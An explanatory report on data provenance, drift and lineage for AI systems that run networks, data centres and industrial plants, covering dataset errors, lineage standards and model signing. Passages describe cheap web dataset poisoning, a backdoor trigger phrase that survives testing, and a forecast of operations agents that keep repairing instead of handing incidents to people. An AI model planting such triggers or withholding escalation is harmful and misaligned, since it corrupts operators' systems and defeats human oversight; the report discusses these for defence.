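# Data Provenance and Drift in AI Systems That Run Networks and Production Environments

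## AI systems that act on networks and production environments

Companies and utilities now use machine learning to help run their computer networks, data centres and industrial plants. A production environment is the live system that serves real users, rather than a test copy. Some AI systems only advise human operators. Others block traffic, move work off a server, change a configuration or adjust a machine, and people may find out only afterwards.

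The data these systems act on is mostly telemetry: the logs, measurements and request traces that a technical system produces about itself. A wrong reading that may mislead one engineer looking at a dashboard can lead an automated system to act on many machines before anyone looks. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google runs its services, that an AI agent's mistake in production can spread further and faster than a human operator's. Their causes for concern include poor data and changes in the production systems that leave a model out of date.

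### Four kinds of system

Traffic and bot scoring is the most common kind on the public internet. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, scores requests to its customers' sites. In Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the main model takes in features (input variables used to make a prediction) of each request, such as headers, session characteristics and browser signals. It estimates the probability that the client is human and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 99, where low scores mean a likely bot. According to Cloudflare's *Bot management*, the score takes effect only through rules that customers write to block, allow, slow down or challenge requests, and customers commonly treat scores below 30 as bot traffic.

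This arrangement splits the decision between two companies. Cloudflare trains the model and the customer picks the threshold. Earlier models stayed fixed for months or years, but customers who accept automatic updates now get a model that Cloudflare retrains more often, and the company advises them to review their rules because scores can shift. A rule that blocks everything below 30 can start to block different visitors although nobody has edited it. (A faulty data file for the bot-scoring system also caused a large Cloudflare outage in November 2025, which a later section describes.)

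Failure prediction models use frequent measurements of a server's memory, disks, processor and network to estimate whether it will soon fail. If the risk looks high, an engineer or a program drains the server, which means moving its work elsewhere and sending it no more. Technicians then diagnose, repair or replace it. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes one such system, Falcon, which ran for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. After an initial settling period, Falcon raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. Its developers had tuned it to raise few false alarms, since each one creates work for engineers. The result indicates how reliable the alerts are, but the number of failures Falcon missed is unknown because the developers kept the total confidential.

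A good score on both counts can still mislead. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) points out that an accurate model may have learned how failures develop, or may have picked up accidental patterns in one workload. A model that relies on accidental patterns is likely to perform worse when the workload changes.

The third field is industrial equipment, where the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as power grids and water plants, are called operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, worked with agencies from five other countries on guidance that sorts the uses of AI in this field by level, from the sensors and valves at the bottom of a plant to the business network at the top. Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models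 that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. One level up, models analyze data from the supervisory system and alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble. Models for a whole site use stored measurements to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Most of these uses produce advice for a person, but a model inside a controller can affect the process directly. The agencies place language models mainly in the business network and say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

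The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool, reads its output and decides what to do next. In IT operations, an agent typically starts from an alert. It searches logs, measurements, records of recent changes and notes on past incidents, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why diagnosis matters. A new release of a payment service stores objects in memory without limit. Payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the service helps for a while, but only undoing the release removes the cause. An agent that misreads the evidence could choose the restart and see the metrics improve. Unlike a scoring model, which receives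 a fixed list of features, an agent selects much of its own evidence as it works, including text that people wrote for other purposes.

### The decision loop

All four kinds of system run the same decision loop, in which they read data, interpret it, choose an action, carry it out and read the result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this loop as follows for Google's AI Operator, an agent that is the first responder to production alerts.

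1. An alert arrives, and the agent runs several investigations in parallel, reading logs and the state of the affected systems.
2. It forms and tests hypotheses about the root cause, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents.
3. It selects a repair, such as taking a group of servers out of service so that traffic goes elsewhere.
4. A separate control program checks the plan against safety rules and then carries it out, or asks a person first.
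5. The agent waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. Otherwise it investigates again and looks for another repair.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure network team divides the work in much the same way among four agents, for intake, planning, execution and verification.

Data faults are easy to miss at the last step, where the loop closes. An action changes the system and, as Zhao and colleagues note, the evidence for later decisions. An alert can clear because the repair worked, because the fault passed by itself, or because the measurements behind the alert stopped arriving. A program that checks only the alert cannot distinguish these cases.

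These systems use three kinds of data at different stages. Training data are the past examples from which developers build the model. Live inputs are the data the model receives when it makes a decision. Labels are records of the true outcomes, such as whether a visitor was a bot or whether a server failed, and developers use them to train the model or check its predictions. Labels often arrive late and take work to collect. Cloudflare lets customers report visitors that its system misjudged. At Google, on-call engineers accept, correct or reject an automatically drafted record of the repair they have just made, and their answers become the standard for judging the agent.

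A bad live input can cause one immediate bad action, while bad training data distort every decision until someone builds a new model. Bad labels are harder to notice because they also corrupt the accuracy measure that would reveal bad inputs or training data.

### How far these systems act without approval

In 2026, AI systems have the most autonomy where the action is narrow and a person would be too slow. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a site with traffic from many machines. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million such attacks at the network level in the third quarter of 2026 without human intervention. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes, mostly before an analyst could have seen the alert. The company's count does not separate attacks stopped by learned models from those stopped by fixed rules, so it measures automation more than AI.

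AI systems that repair IT systems vary in how much they do without a person. Google grades this autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where a system manages a whole incident and changes its strategy as it goes. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents at L2, where a person must approve critical operations, and L3, where it repairs minor incidents by itself. Malik reports that agents at Azure resolve more than 90% of network incidents of well-understood types without a person, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those visibly affected customers. Engineers still handle rare and new failures, so the 90% covers only the types of incident that the company had already judged suitable for agents.

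The research literature shows much less autonomy. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems that use language models and graded each by what its evaluation had tested rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which advise a person who then acts. Six could investigate but change nothing. Only two could alter a system, both within tight limits, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measured recovery and side effects. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether an agent performs better than the engineers it replaces or mainly receives easier incidents.

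Outside the large cloud companies, people mostly keep the final decision. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that agents at the US utility Duke Energy coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lorica adds that most published results on agents come from vendors or from companies that use the agents, and treats the numbers with some scepticism. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026), likewise found that agents mainly advise in network operations, though autonomous systems are gaining ground.

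Surveys have found similar results, though the firms that paid for them sell monitoring software. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Riverbed survey in which 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Just over half said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance, and only 17% had a unified view of their networks, applications, devices and cloud services. It is unclear what the survey's figure for present automation measures, because Pogorelec gives it as 19% of companies' IT operations, while *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) gives it as one in five organisations. According to a Dynatrace survey, humans verify 69% of agents' decisions.

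Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that people should step back further, with agents responding first to every alert and calling a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds that an on-call agent is a form of control system automation, since operations work consists of taking actions that keep a system healthy. A controller that can handle more situations has to be more complex. That complexity might enable an agent to do the job, but it also makes the combined system harder for people to understand when something goes wrong.

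Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about those they cannot fix and do not hand over to people. The agents could make the problem worse with repeated repairs, so that people arrive late to a system that contains the original fault and several failed repairs. They may also have to contend with agents that are still making changes. This is a forecast, which Hochstein supports with aviation accidents in which complex automation behaved unexpectedly. As safeguards, Google's and Azure's agents hand difficult cases to people, and Azure's system automatically undoes a change if a later check fails. But the check also relies on telemetry, so the same telemetry error can lead to a bad repair and then cause the check to pass.

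### An example with 10,000 servers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effects of such errors. A company has 10,000 servers, and on a typical day 20 of them are about to fail. Each day a model scores every server, and a program drains the ones it flags. The model misses 4 of the 20 failing servers and wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,980 healthy ones, or 0.5%.

The program therefore drains the 66 servers the model flags each day, and 16 of those flags (24%) are correct. The model rarely misjudges a healthy server, but healthy servers outnumber failing ones by about 500 to 1, so most flags are false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right about 99.5% of the servers, while a model that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% and would catch no failures.

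A rate of 24% may be good enough if draining a healthy server costs the company little and an unexpected failure costs it a lot. The company may then gladly accept 50 needless drains to catch 16 failures. But it bases that decision on past data, and the numbers can change.

### Drift, provenance and lineage

Suppose the company buys newer servers that normally run hotter. The model then receives temperatures that were rare in its training data. This is input drift, a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs. It may do no harm if the model handles the higher temperatures correctly.

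Suppose a firmware update lets the servers recover from a type of memory error that used to precede crashes. The same error count then no longer indicates the same risk of a crash. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It can occur even when the inputs look ordinary.

The program that collects temperatures might also start sending them in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Every reading would jump even though nothing had happened to the servers. This is an upstream change, in which a source or pipeline changes and alters a model's inputs although the world has not changed. Model drift is the loss of accuracy in a deployed model that results from any of the three.

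Practitioners use these words loosely. "Data drift" can mean input drift alone or any change in the data, and some writers apply "concept drift" to everything that makes a model worse. CISA and ASD's ACSC define model drift as a loss of accuracy over time caused by data that the initial training data did not represent. They also mention changes to production processes, but they don't separate changed inputs from changed meanings, which need different remedies. The company needs new labels and a retrained model after the firmware update. After the switch to Fahrenheit, it needs to correct the unit, and retraining on a mixture of the two scales could make the model worse. A later section gives the formal definitions.

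To choose the right remedy, the company has to find out where its readings came from and what happened to them on the way. Provenance is where a piece of data came from, who produced it and how. For a temperature reading, that includes the sensor, the server containing the sensor and the version of the program that collected the reading. Lineage is the recorded path of data through every copy and transformation to the models and actions that used it. Here the path might run from the collecting program through a five-minute average to a feature, then to a version of the model and the decision to drain a server. Provenance would let an engineer trace the strange temperatures to a new version of the collecting program. With lineage, the engineer could also find out which of the day's 66 drained servers the model had flagged because of those readings.

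## What operators do not know about where their data come from

In the server example, one company owned the sensors, the program that collected their readings, and the model, so its engineers could trace a strange temperature to its cause. Most operators own only part of that path. The rest lies in the data supply chain, all the parties and steps that bring data and models to the operator.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares the AI supply chain with that of processed food. A food manufacturer and its suppliers record the batch number of every ingredient they use. If one batch turns out to be contaminated, the manufacturer can recall only the products that contain it. Comparable records for AI systems are still under development.

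Sheh and Geappen distinguish four roles in handling data. Creators record or label the data, hosts store them, aggregators decide what belongs in a collection, and users train or run models on the result. A single laboratory can fill all four roles, but a dataset gathered from the web may have a vast number of creators and hosts, many of whom don't know they are involved. The scheme is meant to help organisations work out whom to ask about a risk, but its usefulness in practice is untested.

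### The operator's own telemetry

Operators can inspect their own telemetry more closely than any other data. They can read the collection code, visit a sensor and compare it with a second instrument. But they still have to trust the sensor's firmware and clock, and the people who recorded what happened to each machine.

In industrial plants, even the sensor data are often poor. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that good sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites, and that much of the older equipment has no standard data format. Data on rare situations that matter for safety are especially hard to capture. A model may therefore have the fewest examples of the conditions in which its mistakes would do the most harm.

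People often make up for such gaps without noticing. An engineer may know that one old server always reports a full disk, but an agent has that information only if someone has recorded it where the agent will look. For this reason, Sheh and Geappen observe, agents often need cleaner data than people do. Years of telemetry that served an operator's staff well can therefore be unfit for an automated system.

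### Public and purchased datasets

Many developers train or test their models on data that somebody else collected. The best-studied example in network security is CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. The institute's researchers simulated ordinary users on a test network and launched attacks on a known timetable. The dataset contains more than 2.8 million flows. Each flow summarizes one network connection with about 80 features, such as its duration and the size of its packets, and is labeled as benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack.

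Researchers used the CICIDS2017 dataset to build intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, and many took good detection scores as proof that the data were sound. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw packets and the source code of the program that had turned them into flows (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*).

The largest fault was in how that program decided that a connection had ended. Under TCP, the protocol behind many internet connections, each side sends a closing signal when it has nothing more to send, and a normal connection ends only after both have done so. The program treated the connection as over at the first signal and recorded the remaining packets, usually just two, as a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack categories.

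The dataset's makers had also labelled everything that passed between an attacker's machine and a victim's during an attack as part of the attack, although many of those connections carried no data. For example, infected machines tried to reach the server meant to command them, which refused two out of three connections. Engelen and colleagues gave empty connections a separate label, "attempted". This change and the correction of the closing-signal error cut the number of flows labelled as brute-force attacks on websites from 1,507 to 151. They also found that the tool behind the largest attack category contained a mistake that made its attack ineffective, which relabelling cannot fix.

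To measure the effect, they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the original and on the corrected data. Overall accuracy was 99% both times, but F1 improved for individual attack types. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. It rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for traffic from infected machines and from 0.77 to 0.95 for brute-force attacks on websites. Part of this gain comes from a change in the task, because the empty connections that had caused errors in the first model counted as benign in the final test. The higher scores show that the labels had become more consistent, but not that the detector would catch more attacks on a real network.

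The corrected version also had errors. In *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) describe a second re-examination, which Lanvin and colleagues published in 2022. Lanvin's team labelled a port scan (an attacker's search for open entry points) that both earlier versions had missed and that accounts for about 64,000 flows on a single day. They also dealt with duplicate packets, which by Pekar and Jozsa's count make up between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's recording.

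*Fixes for labelling scripts* (mlanvin, 2023), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports two more faults. The original recording had stored some packets in the wrong order, so that a reply came before the request and the flow's source and destination were swapped. A script written to label the data also deleted every row with an empty value. Flows of one packet have empty values because there is no gap between packets to average, and port scans produce many such flows, so almost half of the port-scan flows lost their label. In the discussion that followed, Engelen preferred to replace the empty values with zero, but mlanvin objected that a zero would mean that no data had passed. Someone who downloads the finished table sees only a number and cannot tell that anyone had to make this choice.

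Researchers also disagree about how much the errors affect results. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites Lanvin and colleagues as showing that detection performance changes substantially. Pekar and Jozsa, who compared five versions of the dataset, could not confirm the large improvements that the two earlier teams had reported, and their random forests scored highly on every version. One exception was a single day's traffic, where the share of attacks caught rose from 77% with the original data to 100% with Engelen's correction. But when they trained on only 15 selected features, the model caught 99.7% even with the original data. The effect of the errors therefore depends partly on how the experimenter builds the detector.

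*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) describes CICIDS2017 as still among the most used benchmarks in the field. Its team started from a corrected release and still removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen's version. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) reports that studies that name CICIDS2017 often use different parts of it, and some leave out whole attack types, so their scores are hard to compare.

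Other datasets have similar faults. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the examination to a larger successor from 2018, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems that users have reported in both datasets. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) found errors, imprecise official labels and thin documentation in OpTC, a dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. KDD-Cup99, one of the first public datasets for intrusion detection, came into wide use after 1999, and a review had already found issues in it by 2000, according to *Network Intrusion Detection*.

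These datasets can affect even operators that don't train on them, because scores on the datasets influence which detection methods look promising. An operator that buys a private dataset may be in a weaker position than the researchers who corrected CICIDS2017. Those researchers had the raw packets and the source code, and they could hardly have found the cause of the leftover flows from the finished table alone.

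*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from the provider that the data are free from known compromised material. Such a certificate would have been of little use against the errors in CICIDS2017, because nobody had tampered with that dataset and its errors went unreported for years.

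### Third-party feeds

A feed delivers new data continuously, such as lists of internet addresses linked to attacks, weather forecasts for a grid operator, or a manufacturer's notices about faulty parts. Cloudflare's bot scores are also a feed from the customer's point of view, because the customer receives a number for each request but not the training examples behind it.

The recipient can check whether a feed arrives on time and in the right format, and can compare a sample of entries with its own experience. It has to trust the supplier on how it adds entries and how quickly it removes wrong ones. It may also not know where the supplier gets its data. Two feeds may list the same suspicious address because their suppliers copied the entry from the same place, so a match between them is not necessarily independent confirmation.

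The supplier of a feed is often what Sheh and Geappen call an aggregator, and the customer may never learn who created the data. They warn that an agent is easily misled if the data's host leaves out context or if the agent's developer hasn't designed it to take context into account. For instance, a maintenance notice may apply to only one model of server, and an agent that receives the notice without that detail could drain every server in the building. One remedy they propose is a contract that limits which data hosts an agent may consult, though this doesn't ensure that data from the permitted hosts are correct.

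A feed is also harder to re-examine than a dataset. Engelen and colleagues could return to packets from 2017, but yesterday's version of a feed may be gone unless the operator kept a copy.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model is one that another organisation has trained and that the operator uses as it is or adapts with its own data. The largest are foundation models, which are general-purpose and include the language models inside operations agents. An operator can test how a pretrained model behaves and, if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produced), can examine those too, but the weights do not contain a list of the training data.

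Most developers of foundation models take what Sheh and Geappen call a "trust us" approach, allowing little or no tracing of what went into their models. Many publish a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses. Sheh and Geappen liken it to a nutrition label rather than a list of ingredients. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project that scores developers on what they disclose, has also found that training data is one of the subjects they are least open about.

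Much training data comes from the web, where outsiders can alter it cheaply. Some large collections contain only links, and each user downloads the linked material separately. When a web address lapses, a new owner can replace the material originally selected for the collection. According to the NSA guidance, gaining enough control to poison such a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some, such as the image collection COYO-700M. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so a false edit can enter a copy before volunteers remove it. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have altered as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

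These figures, from 2023 research into what attackers could do, show that money is not much of an obstacle. They don't count actual attacks, and controlling part of a dataset is only a first step towards making a particular operator's model fail.

Digital fingerprints of the original files can reveal whether the files behind a collection of links have since changed. Data crawled from the open web have no trusted original to compare with, and the guidance advises organisations that cannot check such data to avoid them for now. It also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them.

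Research that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 casts doubt on that last defence. A small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to make language models of different sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The experiment leaves open whether so few documents could teach an agent more complex behaviour, such as choosing the wrong repair.

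Even an operator that adapts a foundation model with carefully checked data may inherit faults from that model. Sometimes the operator doesn't know which model is answering. Sheh and Geappen imagine a hospital chatbot that normally uses a specialised medical model but silently switches to a general one when the first is unavailable. They suggest that the hospital insist on a visible notice when this happens, so that doctors know they are getting the weaker system.

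### AI inside vendors' equipment

An operator can acquire an AI model without choosing to. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Software updates can also add AI to existing devices. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet for medical records that receives an update with an AI-assisted keyboard. Staff may not realise that the device now influences what they enter, and their records may later be used as data for another system.

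The operator can observe what such a device puts out and which connections it makes on the network. It depends on the vendor for almost everything else. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a lack of openness can conceal functions that contact outside systems or change standard engineering procedures. They advise operators of critical infrastructure to ask vendors for the following:

- a contract that describes the AI features in detail
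- an inventory of software components and information on the models' supply chain, including where the models run
- notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- clear limits on the vendor's use of the plant's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can work on site without constant access to the internet
- control over when AI features are on or off.

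The third request covers more than an ordinary security notice, since a model can misjudge a worn pump even if its software has no security flaw. The list does not expressly cover which machines or plants the vendor's training data came from. This matters because a model trained on data from new pumps in a cool climate may do badly on old pumps in a hot one, and the vendor may be the only party able to see the mismatch in advance.

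None of this advice indicates how often vendors agree to such demands. A small utility that depends on one supplier will have less bargaining power than a national grid operator. Sheh and Geappen observe that in supply chains without strict rules, end users tend to carry the most risk and know the least about it.

### What performance tests reveal and what they miss

A model that finds failing servers on an operator's own network is useful wherever its training data came from, and the operator can test this without help from suppliers. The test would expose a model that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit, one that learned from machines unlike the operator's, or one whose training labels were so poor that it learned nothing useful. Pekar and Jozsa's high scores suggest that some models tolerate a lot of error in their training data.

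The reply holds only if the labels in the test are right. If they share an error with the training labels, a model scores higher by repeating it. For the day of the overlooked port scan, Pekar and Jozsa's model reached an accuracy of 99.99% with Engelen's version, in which about 64,000 scan flows were labelled benign, and 99.65% with the version that labelled those flows as attacks. A buyer who compared the two figures would have preferred the model that had learned to treat port scans as harmless. As with the failing servers, labelled attacks were so rare in Engelen's version that a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.94%.

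Overall accuracy also hid a failure on the original CICIDS2017 data, where the random forest that Engelen and colleagues trained missed 55% of the traffic from infected machines. Separate scores for each type of attack would have revealed it.

Separate scores can still be high for the wrong reasons. One attack in the dataset ties up a web server by sending it fragments of requests at intervals. The model's F1 score for this attack was 0.98 before the corrections and 0.99 after them, although the corrections had removed almost 70% of the flows. After the corrections, however, the model began to rely on the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at. The first model had also learned to recognise infected machines by signs of a failed connection, which could cause many false alarms on a network where connections often fail for ordinary reasons. Engelen and colleagues therefore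 recommend checking which features a model relies on and examining its mistakes by hand.

Duplicates can also inflate a score by putting copies of the same flow in both the training and the test data, which lets the model recall flows it has already seen. Testing on data that the operator collected separately largely avoids this and may also expose some shortcuts.

Deliberate tampering is harder to detect with any of these methods. A model with a hidden response to a particular phrase can behave normally on every input without that phrase, so it passes testing unless the testers happen to include the phrase.

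Test results are also of limited help once somebody discovers a fault in the training data. Suppose a supplier announces that it mislabelled a batch of disk-failure records two years ago. An operator can withdraw the affected models and keep the others running if it knows which ones were trained on that batch. If it has only test scores, it has to suspect every model from that supplier, and the faulty ones may already have passed its tests.

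## Keeping a record of data origins and changes

Operators often cannot work out afterwards which data went into a model, because routine data work destroys the evidence.

### How lineage gets lost

Suppose an analyst at the company with 10,000 servers joins the table of temperatures to a table of server ages, saves the result under a new name and trains a model on it. If the analyst ran the join by hand, outside the scheduled pipeline, no log links the new table to the temperatures. Similarly, if an engineer corrects twenty unusual readings in a spreadsheet, there is no record of what changed or why.

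Many pipelines rebuild a table every night under the same name. A record that a model was trained on "server_features" therefore doesn't identify the training data, because Monday's contents are gone by Tuesday. Companies also delete logs after weeks or months to save storage and limit the exposure of sensitive data, unless the law requires them to keep records longer. A model may stay in service well after its training logs have been deleted.

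Models derived from other models have a longer history to record. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, and others then fine-tune the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found that they varied widely in size and structure. Models with the same parent tended to have metadata and documentation more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Because these similarities are a poor way to identify a model's parent, someone has to record it.

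### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity and may be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term covers much more than language-model agents.

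The server company could build its record as follows.

1. It gives every version of a table or model its own identifier. Monday's and Tuesday's feature tables become two entities, even if they share a name.
2. It records each activity with its start, its end, the entities it used and the entities it generated. A training run, for example, used version 61 of the feature table and generated model 17.
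3. It records derivation separately, because an activity can use something that has no effect on the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, although the same activity involved both.
4. It names the agents, such as the version of the program that ran and the engineer on whose behalf it ran.

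The same scheme covers manual fixes. When an engineer corrects the table, the correction is an activity that used one version of the table and generated the next, and the engineer is the responsible agent.

A record of how a company made a model does not show who decided to put it into service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also recording owners, approvals, waivers and limits on use. According to the paper, such records are likely to have gaps because no single organisation controls a language model's whole life cycle.

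### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A PROV record is only a set of statements, and anyone with access could alter them or the data they describe. A content hash helps detect changes to the data. A program computes this short code from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. If the record holds the hash of version 61, an engineer can later check whether a file with that name still has the same contents.

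A digital signature links data to its signer. The signer uses a private key to sign a hash of the data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact data.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the entire log could still recompute the chain, so it helps to regularly give the latest hash to an outside party.

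The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies combines these techniques. It recommends a signed, append-only database of data changes, designed so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. The organisation signs the original data when it receives it, and whoever later revises the data signs the revision. Each lasting change, even the cropping of an image, is added as a new entry with a description. Before each training run, the organisation verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database.

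Other recommendations concern external data. The digital fingerprints for linked files are hashes, and users discard any download that does not match. Curators also collect the files again periodically to check whether they have changed. Before training, the guidance asks organisations to check that metadata (descriptions of how, when and why someone collected the data) are complete and consistent.

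The agencies concede that an organisation may need to delete old material from its append-only database. It could delete the data and keep the entry with its hash. This preserves the lineage, but nobody can then recompute anything from the deleted data.

### A sensor feed that was wrong for six days

An invented incident shows how engineers would use such a record. The server company installs version 4.2 of the program that collects temperatures. In one hall, which holds 2,000 of the 10,000 servers, the new version reports every temperature eight degrees too high. Model 17 now drains 40 servers a day in that hall instead of the usual 13, and still drains 53 a day elsewhere. After the fourth day, a scheduled training run uses the new data to produce model 18, which makes all decisions on days five and six and, for simplicity, drains the same number of servers a day in each place. An engineer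 discovers the fault at the end of the sixth day, after the company has drained 558 servers.

The engineers first trace forward from the wrong readings to six daily versions of the table of averages, six versions of the feature table, model 18, and the drains that depended on any of them. All 240 drains in the affected hall used wrong temperatures. Another 106 drains, in other halls on the last two days, used correct temperatures but relied on model 18, which had learned from wrong ones. The engineers therefore have 346 drains to review. The remaining 212 have no connection to the fault.

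Many of those 346 may still have been right, because at its usual rate model 17 would have drained about 78 servers in the affected hall over six days. To find out which drains were unnecessary, the engineers subtract eight degrees from the raw readings, recompute the features and run model 17 on them.

The engineers also trace backward from one odd drain on day six, following the record to model 18, its training table, the averages, the readings and finally version 4.2 of the collecting program. The last clean state consists of version 4.1, the final feature table built from its readings, and model 17. The engineers restore the old program and model immediately, then rebuild the six days of features and train a replacement for model 18. They can keep the readings from the other halls. The restored state is free of this fault but may still contain older errors.

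Each missing link would take away part of this procedure.

| Missing link | What the engineers can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Program version on each reading | Tell exactly when the fault began, except by looking for a jump in the temperatures |
| Join between temperatures and another table | Find the models trained on the joined table |
| Earlier versions of the feature table | Restore the last clean table, unless the raw readings survive to rebuild it |
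| Training data of model 18 | Tell whether the model learned from wrong readings, so they must suspect every model trained since the fault began |
| Model version and inputs for each drain | Separate the 346 suspect drains from the other 212 |

An unrecorded join may do the most harm because the trace still looks complete. Engineers can tell that something is missing with the other gaps, but here they could mistake a faulty model for a sound one and keep it in service.

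### Automatic collection with OpenLineage

People forget to write such records, especially during an incident, so companies have their data programs produce them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenLineage as the dominant open standard for this. In OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a job is a defined piece of work, such as a nightly query. A run is one occurrence of a job, and a dataset is what the run reads or writes. Runs and datasets correspond roughly to PROV's activities and entities. A program sends a message when a run starts and another when it finishes or fails. A central service combines the messages from many programs into one graph.

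OpenLineage has extra blocks of metadata, called facets, that can record the version of the source code, the number of rows and missing values, and whether a run overwrote a table. A facet can also record the version of a dataset, but only if the storage system keeps versions. If it doesn't, engineers can learn that a job replaced a table but can't recover the old contents.

The lineage graph is only as complete as the messages it is built from. On 1 September 2026, OpenLineage (2026) released version 1.53.0, which fixed many faults in earlier versions. Some versions missed tables that a query read only inside a condition. Others lost the link between source and target when certain Databricks commands copied, updated or deleted data, or reported a table as written when a job had only read it. According to NewReleases' *OpenLineage/OpenLineage 1.47.0*, which reproduces the notes to an earlier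 version, a badly formed storage address had "silently dropped all lineage events". It is unclear from the notes how often these faults affected real pipelines, but the faults suggest that a company should test its lineage system by running queries with known inputs and checking the resulting graph against those inputs.

A graph can also contain too many links. If a job reads five tables and writes four, a system that assumes every output depends on every input draws 20 links, most of which may be false. These false links would make the engineers withdraw healthy tables and models. The new release lets a program declare the exact relationships, and under OpenLineage's instructions, systems that receive such a declaration should not infer any others.

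Records of individual columns help when only one column of a table is wrong, as with the temperatures. Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025) report in *LINEAGEX* that existing tools for tracking columns either add overhead because they run as part of query execution, or are not accurate enough. Their program traces each column's origin from the text of queries written in SQL, the usual language for databases. This avoids the overhead, but the program cannot trace a correction made in a spreadsheet, because there is no query to read.

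### Signed models

An operator that downloads a model needs to know that it received the files the developer published. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, writing on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, describe a common format for this in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025). The developer lists the hash of every file that belongs to the model, such as its weights and configuration, and can also include datasets. One signature covers the whole list and is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the identity it expects.

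That last step matters because an attacker can also sign a model. When Google (2023) began promoting model signing, it said that a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the person who tampered with it. A recipient that accepts any valid signature can only trace the attacker, perhaps too late to prevent harm.

A signature on a model does not show what went into making it. Google proposed combining signatures with SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built. Maruseac and colleagues planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI to add training data sources, model version and hardware to their format. The coalition's paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also treats model signatures as a step towards tamper-proof metadata records.

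### Inventories of AI components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of software components, the kind of ingredient list that model cards lack. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the inventory. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

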